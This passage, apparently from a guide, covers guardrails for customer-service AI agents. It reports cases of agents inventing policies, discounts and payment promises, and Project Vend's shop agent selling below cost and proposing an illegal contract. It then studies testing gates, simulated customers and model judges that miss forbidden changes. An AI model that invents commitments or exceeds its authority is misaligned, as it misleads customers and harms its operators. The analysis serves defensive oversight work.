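The best-documented case of a false promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduced fare six days later.

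Air Canada refused because its policy excluded requests made after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page with this policy. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still argued that it wasn't liable for them. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

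A gate on refunds would not have helped, since the chatbot only gave information. An output check that compared the reply with the linked page could have caught the contradiction. If the check had instead used an outdated document with the 90-day rule, it would have passed the reply, but the airline could have found such a conflict beforehand by comparing its own texts.

The decision doesn't establish that a model invented the policy, because Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked. The reply may have come from a script that an employee wrote, in which case every customer who asked would have received the same wrong answer. Many accounts still treat the case as an example of a model inventing a policy, including PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), which says the chatbot fabricated it.

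### The policy that Cursor's support agent invented

The error at Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, did come from a language model. In April 2025, Cursor began logging users out when they switched between devices. According to *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), customers who asked about the logouts got an email from "Sam" that called them "expected behavior" under a new policy. The news site eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription" as "a core security feature".

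Sam was an AI agent, and the policy didn't exist. The story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the founders, then apologised and said the company was investigating a bug.

As in the Air Canada case, the agent used only words, so a gate would have had nothing to block. A sensor that compares replies with the company's documents would have had a good chance of catching this reply, because no document mentioned such a policy. A stricter output check could use code to compare every policy the agent mentions against a list of current policies, though a model would still have to find the mentions in the text.

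Neither check could have produced an explanation of why customers were being logged out, because the company was still looking for the cause. The agent's best available reply was that it didn't know and would pass the question to an engineer. A simple count of support topics could also have flagged several customers reporting the same new problem within a few days.

### Project Vend

In Project Vend, Anthropic and the AI-safety company Andon Labs let an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which were to make a profit and included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

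Claudius lost money. Anthropic reports, for example, that Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but offered them again within days.

A second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent more tools. The table lists errors from both phases, along with controls that could have caught them and controls that would not have.

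| Error | Would have caught it | Would not have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked customers to pay into an invented account | Code that compares account names in replies with the real one | A gate on prices |
| Set prices below cost | A gate that compares the price with the purchase cost | An output check on tone |
| Brought discounts back after ending them | A gate on discount codes | A note of the plan that the agent can ignore |
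| Didn't take up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 | An alert to an employee about offers far above cost | Any gate, because the agent did nothing |
| Was ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be bought in January | A rule that an employee must approve every contract | A list of forbidden products |
| Offered someone a security job at $10 an hour | An output check for offers of employment | A gate, because the agent called no tool |

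The onion contract would have broken a 1958 US law that bans trading onion futures. Hardly anyone would think to write a rule about onions, but a general rule about contracts would have been enough to prevent it. The job offer paid less than California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone.

In the second phase, weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) names forced procedures as one of the most effective changes. Before quoting a price or delivery date, the agent had to check both with its research tools. This requirement was an instruction in the prompt, so it isn't evidence for procedures enforced by code. Anthropic also changed the model and the tools at about the same time, and its employees were growing tired of asking for discounts, so nobody can tell how much the procedures contributed.

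One control did stay outside the model. Claudius had no access to a payment interface, so a person had to approve its purchases.

Anthropic also added a supervisor, an agent called Seymour Cash that acted as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. The shop was replacing some of the discounts with refunds and credits. A limit on the total value of discounts, refunds and credits would have covered all three.

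Anthropic thinks the supervisor helped little because it ran on the same model as Claudius and shared its blind spots. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the project led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

### An invented discount and an unenforceable promise

Two later cases also involved promises, though neither is as well documented as Moffatt's. The owner of a small British shop described the first on Reddit in February 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount*, a customer talked the shop's AI assistant into a 25% discount, negotiated it up to 80%, and placed an order of more than £8,000. The owner tried to cancel the order, and the customer threatened to take him to court.

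*AI客服传「自作主张」生成两折优惠* (2026), from the Hong Kong news site Sing Tao Headline, reports that the assistant had worked well for over six months, answering basic questions outside office hours. In the hour-long conversation, the customer praised its arithmetic and asked about discounts on a hypothetical order. The assistant then produced a discount code that didn't exist in the shop's system. The owner said that a person had to approve every discount and that the assistant had no authority over money.

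If this account is accurate, that approval rule didn't apply to what the assistant wrote. An output check could have compared every code and percentage in a draft with the shop's current offers and blocked any that didn't match. Such a check needs no model, because codes and percentages have a recognisable format. The checkout could also have rejected the unknown code, but the reports don't explain how the order went through. A check for rudeness or banned topics would have found nothing wrong.

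The second case reached a court in China. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, reports that a man named Liang used a general AI app in June 2025 to look up a university. The app invented a campus and insisted it existed. According to the Chinese outlet City News Service, the app's replies also included a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advice to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan.

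In January 2026 the court dismissed his claim. It held that an AI system can't make a legally binding promise by itself and that the developer hadn't authorised this one. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that the judgment is final and that Chinese courts ask whether the provider was at fault. An output check for offers of money could have caught the promise, but catching the invented campus would have required a reliable list of the university's sites.

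Moffatt won and Liang lost, but the cases were in different countries and concerned different kinds of information. Liang's app answered questions about someone else's university, while Air Canada's chatbot described the airline's own refund terms to a customer, who paid full fare because of what it said. An airline's service agent is also describing its own company's terms whenever it talks about refunds.

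## How guardrails are tested before and after launch

The airline's cancellation gate is only six lines long, but a mistake in any line could allow improper refunds or block valid ones. Developers can find many such mistakes by running the gate on invented bookings before an agent uses it.

### Testing one rule at a time

A unit test gives a piece of code a fixed input and compares the result with the right answer. For a gate, the most useful inputs lie just inside or outside a limit, or trigger two rules at once. The passengers in this table have no insurance unless otherwise noted.

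| Invented booking | Right decision | Likely fault if the gate disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, 23 hours 59 minutes old | Allow | The code reads the purchase time in the wrong time zone |
| Basic economy, 24 hours 1 minute old | Reject | The code rounds ages down to whole hours |
| Ten hours old, first leg already flown | Reject | The 24-hour line runs before the line about flown segments |
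| Basic economy, 72 hours old, flight cancelled by the airline | Allow | The flight's status doesn't reach the gate |
| Economy, insured against illness, customer changed her mind | Reject | The code checks only that insurance exists |
| Purchase time recorded without a time zone | Reject, or send to an employee | The gate fails open |

Developers can check the tests themselves by deleting one line of the gate at a time, which should make at least one test fail. If no test fails, a later mistake in that line would also go unnoticed.

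Unit tests check the code against someone's reading of the policy. If a developer misreads the policy and writes both the gate and its tests, every test will still pass. It is safer to have someone from the refunds desk supply the correct decision for each test.

A check that uses a model needs many more test cases, because its verdict can depend on the wording. To test the rule that forbids unauthorised refund promises, the airline needs promises that avoid the word "refund" and refusals that contain it, and it needs to run each one several times.

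The parts also have to work together. Bae describes integration tests at Decagon, which check that the agent retrieves the right data and triggers the right tools.

### Auditing each block

Once the gate runs with an agent, someone has to check whether its blocks are correct. Reddy and colleagues found that their baggage gate was inaccurate by checking its blocks against the reference solutions to the test tasks. A company has no such solutions for real requests, so an employee has to check each block against the booking and the policy.

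This audit can't find misses, and its results depend on what the test customers ask for. Reddy and colleagues also tried five gates on WorkBench, a set of office tasks, and only one ever fired. The tasks rarely gave the agent a reason to break a rule. They conclude that a test of gates has to include requests that lead agents to break rules.

Such a test will exaggerate the benefit in ordinary use. Reddy and colleagues break down a gate's effect on the overall success rate as

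overall gain ≈ share of tasks where a gate fires × gain in those tasks

In one airline test, gates fired in about half of the tasks and raised the success rate on those tasks by about 19 percentage points. If gates fired in 1% of an airline's conversations, the same improvement would raise its overall success rate by about 0.2 points. The gates could still be worth having because they would prevent improper refunds.

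### How τ-bench simulates customers

Unit tests can't show how an agent behaves over a whole conversation, so developers have a second model play the customer. τ-bench, which supplied the airline policy used here, works this way. Its airline database has 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026), and the agent has 13 tools, 6 of which change data. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks.

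A task based on the customer with the three-day-old ticket could run like this.

1. The model playing the customer receives instructions that the agent can't see: "You want a refund for your ticket. Say you booked it last night, and insist once if the agent refuses."
2. The agent receives the policy and the tools. It can read or change the database only through those tools.
3. The two models exchange messages. The customer model sees the agent's replies but not its tool calls.
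4. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with the correct final state. Here, the booking should be unchanged.
5. If the task requires the agent to provide certain information, code also looks for it in the replies.

Yao and colleagues write the score as

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the database is right and r_output is 1 if the replies contain everything required. Both are otherwise 0, so the agent must pass both parts. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) notes that the second part looks for exact pieces of text. An agent that writes "two hundred dollars" could therefore fail if the answer key says "200".

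An agent that refuses every request would pass the task above, and so would a gate that blocks every action. A company that writes its own tasks therefore needs to include customers who are entitled to a change as well as customers who aren't.

Testing gates also requires changing the scoring software, which replays the agent's calls on a fresh copy of the database without gates. Reddy and colleagues had to remove blocked calls from the recording before the replay. Otherwise, a cancellation that the gate had stopped could have gone through in the replay and counted against the agent.

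Sierra, whose research team developed τ-bench, published τ²-bench in June 2025. It adds tasks in which the customer also has to act. In the telecom tasks, which involve faulty phones, the model playing the customer has its own tools (*J-tau*, 2026). For example, the agent might be able to check the customer's account, but only the customer can turn off flight mode. The agent has to give clear instructions and find out whether the customer followed them.

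### How realistic the simulated customers are

*How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) found that the model playing the customer also departs from its instructions at times, typically late in a conversation. If that model was supposed to refuse any flight over $300 but accepts one for $350, the agent fails the task even though it did what the customer asked.

Testers can check for some of these errors. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025), which studies difficult customers, uses another model to check that the simulated customer has told the agent everything it needs. If the customer has, a failed task is more likely to be the agent's fault.

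A more direct test is to replace the simulated customer with a person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) did this on 165 τ-bench tasks and kept the agent and the scoring the same, so that any difference would come from the customer. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. A good score with simulated customers is therefore a reason to run a careful live test, but it doesn't predict the failure rate with real customers.

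### Current scores and faulty answer keys

In the original 2024 tests, gpt-4o completed about a third of the airline tasks. On 20 November 2026, GPT-5.1 had the best score for the airline tasks on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, at 80.0%. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to companies that host models, uses these tasks to compare the hosts. It chose them because models generally score well on them, so the page isn't a ranking of the strongest models.

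Scores from different years are hard to compare because the tasks have changed. According to Princeton's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults. The best agent in its table completed 58.8% of the full set. One agent scored 83.1% on the 26 remaining tasks.

Princeton lists the kinds of fault it removed, such as wrong passenger details, vague descriptions and past dates. Some answer keys required cancellations that the policy forbids. These keys are especially misleading in a test of guardrails, because a correct block counts as a false one.

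Consistency also needs to be read alongside accuracy. On the cleaner tasks, Princeton's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an outcome consistency score of 0.58 for an agent with 72% accuracy and 0.69 for one with 32% accuracy.

Others have also corrected the tasks. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) includes fixes from Anthropic and from an audit by Amazon. But *J-tau*, published seven months later, says that some tasks still have no solution or no single right answer. It also says that the way the benchmark combines scores overestimates some models.

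### Harder successors

τ³-bench adds a banking domain in which the agent has to find the relevant rules in 698 documents. At launch in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the tasks, and only about 40% when it received exactly the documents it needed. Models therefore also had trouble applying the rules. Scores have since risen, and Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%.

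Another extension tests phone calls with accents, background noise and interruptions. Sierra's *τ-voice* reports that the best voice agent score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, while the best text agents reached about 85%. Many calls fail at the identity check because the agent mishears a name or email address and can't continue.

*τ^τ-Bench* (2026) tests whether an AI system can build a customer-service agent. It gives a coding agent a company's records, an existing codebase and a client to question, then tests the finished agent on simulated customers. Agents built by the best set-up, Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code, passed 23.9% of these conversations. The coding agents asked the client almost no questions and tended to deliver the first design that ran. A company that has an AI system write its agent and guardrails therefore still has to test them itself.

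### Three scores for the same conversations

Benchmark scores rely on answer keys, which a live service doesn't have, so companies often use a model as a judge to read each transcript and decide whether the agent did well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested whether such a judge gives the same results as the benchmark.

Im ran 50 airline tasks and 40 retail tasks from τ²-bench with two agents, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of four gate settings, for a total of 2,160 conversations. Im then scored them all in several ways:

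- The benchmark's own scoring compared the final database and the agent's actions with the answer key.
- A model judge, gpt-4.1-mini, read the transcript and the tool calls. Im ran it both with and without the policy.
- A simple write check, made of ordinary code, compared two facts: whether the task called for a change to the data, and whether one took place.

Two people also labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing these scores. They judged separately whether the agent had handled the request correctly, followed the policy, and been right to change the data or leave it alone.

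The table gives the share of all conversations that each method passed. The first, second and last figures follow from Im's counts, and the other two are estimates from the labelled sample.

| Method | Conversations passed |
|---|---|
| Model judge without the policy | 96% |
| Simple write check | 77% |
| People: the agent followed the policy | 69% |
| People: the agent handled the request correctly | 57% |
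| The benchmark's own scoring | 53% |

When the judge scored the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. But it agreed with the benchmark on only 56.2% of conversations. The benchmark failed 1,007 conversations, and the judge passed 929 of them, which accounted for nearly all the disagreements.

### Forbidden changes that judges approved

In 11 of the labelled conversations, the people confirmed that the agent had made a change it shouldn't have. In one, it cancelled a booking against policy, and the conversation ended politely. Im ran three judges on the full transcripts of the labelled conversations. The table shows how many of the 11 they passed, and how many of the 55 fully correct conversations they failed.

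| Method | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple write check | 0 | 2 |
| The benchmark's own scoring | 0 | 9 |

The weaker judges passed nearly everything, with or without the policy. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change when it had the policy, but it also rejected most of the correct conversations.

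The write check did well partly because the answer key specified whether a change was due. It also can't verify that the agent made the right change, so it would pass an agent that cancelled Sunday's flight instead of Friday's. Human reviewers found 53 conversations with a wrong decision about changing data, and the write check caught 24 of them. In most of the ones it missed, a change was due, but the agent got its content or timing wrong.

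The benchmark's scoring can also miss policy violations because it mainly checks the outcome. Im cites Rabinovich and colleagues' study of the same airline tasks, in which 8% to 17% of the calls that changed data broke the policy even though the final database was correct.

Im's sample of forbidden changes is small, all the judges came from OpenAI, and the two labellers were Im and a colleague, so the exact rates may not apply elsewhere. But the study shows that a judge can be consistent and still miss a serious kind of failure.

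### What a compliance rate means

A vendor might tell the airline that its agent follows the policy in 96% of conversations. The airline would learn little from that figure if it came from a judge like Im's, because the judge would also mark most violations as compliant. Im ran four automatic methods on all the conversations, and none matched the human verdicts on policy compliance better than a rule that always answers "compliant".

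The people also found it hard to agree. Their verdicts on compliance matched in 65% of conversations at first, and in 74% after they decided to judge only whether the final state complied with the policy. Two companies could therefore report different compliance rates for the same agent because one counts a missing confirmation as a violation and the other doesn't.

The airline should ask the vendor how it defines a violation, how many known violations its judge caught, and how many correct conversations the judge wrongly marked as violations. For rules that depend on a record, such as the cancellation rule, the airline should ask the vendor to use code to count forbidden changes.

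### Running a guardrail without letting it act

Before letting a new guardrail block anything, the airline can test it on real conversations in shadow mode. The guardrail checks every reply or action the agent proposes and records whether it would block it, but the agent proceeds either way. Employees then review the recorded blocks. The airline has to keep its existing controls on during the test because the new guardrail doesn't prevent anything yet.

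One of Im's four gate settings worked this way, and it shows what such a run can reveal. The model gpt-4.1-mini checked each proposed change against the policy, but it received only the first 800 characters of each message in the conversation. In the retail tasks, 59% of the tool results were longer than that.

In one conversation, the agent proposed a valid change to an order. The order's status was at character 950 of the tool result, so the gate didn't receive it. The gate rejected the change five times, mostly because the status "is not confirmed by the conversation". This happened in the strictest setting, where repeated rejections end the conversation, so the customer didn't get the change. The shadow setting would have logged the same faulty rejections but let the change through.

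A unit test with a short invented order would have missed this fault, because the status would have fallen within the first 800 characters. Shadow mode uses records of realistic length. It also shows how long a check takes when the service is busy and how often it crashes.

Like a replay of old logs, it can't show how the agent and the customer would react to a block, so the airline should base its estimate on the first block in each conversation.

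### Release to a small share of customers

To find out how people react, the airline has to let the guardrail act. In a staged release, the airline starts with perhaps 1% of customers and increases the share if nothing goes wrong. It also needs a way to switch the guardrail off quickly.

The airline should assign customers rather than conversations to the new version. Otherwise, a customer who gets a refusal could start a new conversation, reach the old version and get her refund. The results would then count one success for each version.

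A 1% release at an airline with 10,000 conversations a day would cover 700 conversations in its first week. By the same calculation as for false blocks over many turns, a fault that affects 1 conversation in 100 is almost certain to occur in that week, and it would affect about 7 conversations instead of the roughly 700 it would affect in a full release. A fault that affects 1 in 1,000 has a 50% chance of occurring, and one that affects 1 in 10,000 has a 7% chance. A small release therefore limits the damage from common faults but will usually miss rare ones.

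Changes in ordinary rates also take time to detect. Suppose 10% of conversations normally go to an employee and the new gate raises this to 12%. The airline would need to run roughly 2,000 conversations through the gate for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That takes about 20 days if the gate is applied to 1% of conversations and 2 days if it is applied to 10%.

The handover rate may rise because the gate is faulty or because the agent is passing on difficult cases that it used to get wrong. Employees can record whether each conversation they receive needed a person, and the airline can compare their answers between the two versions.

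### Reviewing live conversations

After a full release, the airline still has to look for failures. Employees can read only a small sample of conversations, so companies use models to review the rest. Decagon's Watchtower checks every conversation against criteria the client company chooses, such as compliance risks or signs of frustration. Bae says it can distinguish a casual use of the word "cancel" from a customer who intends to leave.

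Sierra has similar models, called monitors. By default, they check whether a conversation is coherent, free of repetition, grounded in verified facts and appropriate in tone. Businesses can add their own monitors in plain language, and each alert links to the transcript. Neither company reports error rates for these reviews or for its supervisors, or how many handovers are unnecessary.

A conversation could pass all four of Sierra's default checks even though the agent cancelled a booking it shouldn't have. For rules that code can check, a better method is for the airline to run a program each night that lists every booking cancelled that day and applies the cancellation rule to the record as it stood before the change. Because the program starts from the database, it also finds cancellations that bypassed the gate, such as those made inside a rebooking tool. Someone other than the gate's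 developer should write the program, or it may repeat the gate's mistakes.

Replies need human review as well, and the sample has to include conversations that the monitor didn't flag. Suppose the monitor flags 200 of a day's 10,000 conversations. Employees read 100 flagged ones and find 30 violations, then read 100 of the other 9,800 and find 1. Each flagged conversation they read represents 2, and each unflagged one represents 98. The estimate is

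30 × 2 + 1 × 98 = 158 violations

A company that read only flagged conversations would have estimated 60 violations. The higher estimate is very uncertain, because more than half of it comes from a single conversation. One violation in a sample of 100 is consistent with anywhere from a handful to more than 500 violations among the unflagged conversations. The airline can narrow this range by reading more unflagged conversations each day and combining the results over a month.

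Complaints reveal false blocks more readily than misses, because customers have a reason to complain when the gate blocks a valid refund but not when they receive a refund by mistake.

### Retesting after a change

The airline has to repeat its tests whenever it changes the model, the prompt, a tool or the policy. If it extends the cancellation period from 24 to 48 hours, the result for the test booking that is 24 hours and 1 minute old should change from "reject" to "allow". Most other tests should give the same results as before.

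Companies that use Decagon can replay old customer conversations with a new version of the agent. This works well until the new agent's reply differs from the old one, because the recorded customer's next message still answers the old reply. If the old agent asked for a booking number and the new one asks for an email address, the recorded customer still gives the booking number. Simulated customers can respond to the new reply, so they complement replays.

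Results also vary when nothing important has changed. Im ran the 50 airline tasks with the benchmark's standard agent and again with the gate software installed but switched off. The average score was 0.36 both times, but seven tasks succeeded only in the first run and seven others only in the second. A developer who looked at individual tasks could have blamed the software for seven new failures. Developers therefore need to run each task several times to tell whether an update has made the agent worse.

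The judge also needs retesting when its model changes. In Im's study, replacing gpt-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy in both prompts, raised the number of correct conversations that the judge failed from 0 to 40 out of 55. On a live service, such an upgrade would look like a sudden drop in the agent's quality. The airline can keep a set of conversations labelled by people and test each new judge on it before putting that judge into use.

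Im suggests a cheaper routine for checking changes to data. After each update, the company runs its test conversations, scores the logs with the write check, which needs no model, and sends a person only the conversations whose result changed.

### How many clean conversations prove a low failure rate

Suppose the airline wants to show that its agent makes a forbidden refund in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

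(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the airline needs about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If one failure occurs, it needs about 47,000 in total.

The same calculation shows how much a perfect record is worth. Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks, and their passenger gate was right in all 9. If the blocks were independent, up to about 2% of the cancellation gate's blocks could be wrong in the long run, but up to 28% of the passenger gate's. (For such small numbers, the exact formula gives a lower bound than 3/n.)

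Those blocks weren't independent, because they came from repeated runs of the same tasks. Simulated tests generally have this problem. The airline could run 50 tasks 600 times each to get 30,000 conversations. But if each task either always succeeds or always fails, the airline has effectively tested only 50 cases, and the bound is about 6%.

Live traffic is more varied, and this airline has 30,000 conversations every three days, but someone still has to check that none of them contained a failure. Reading them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one employee.

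If a model does the reading, it will miss some failures. When it catches only a share r of them, the bound becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n × r)

GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 5 of Im's 11 forbidden changes. If it caught the same share at the airline, 30,000 conversations without an alarm would show only that the failure rate is below about 2.2 in 10,000. With gpt-4.1-mini, which caught 1 of the 11, the bound would be 11 in 10,000. Both figures are rough because 11 cases are too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate well. If the reviewer can't detect a certain kind of failure at all, reviewing more conversations won't give a bound on how often it happens.

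The calculation also assumes that future conversations will resemble past ones. Suppose 1% of the airline's conversations are about flights cancelled by storms, and the agent makes a forbidden refund in 1% of those and in no others. The overall rate is then 1 in 10,000. About 300 of the 30,000 conversations involve storms, and there is a 5% chance that none of those 300 contains a failure.

Then a large storm closes several airports, and half of all conversations are about cancelled flights. The agent and the guardrails haven't changed, but the failure rate rises to 1 in 200. At 10,000 conversations a day, that is 50 forbidden refunds instead of 1. The airline can prepare for this by calculating a separate upper bound on the failure rate for each type of request. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for conversations about cancelled flights, it would need 30,000 of them, which would take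 300 days to collect at the normal volume.
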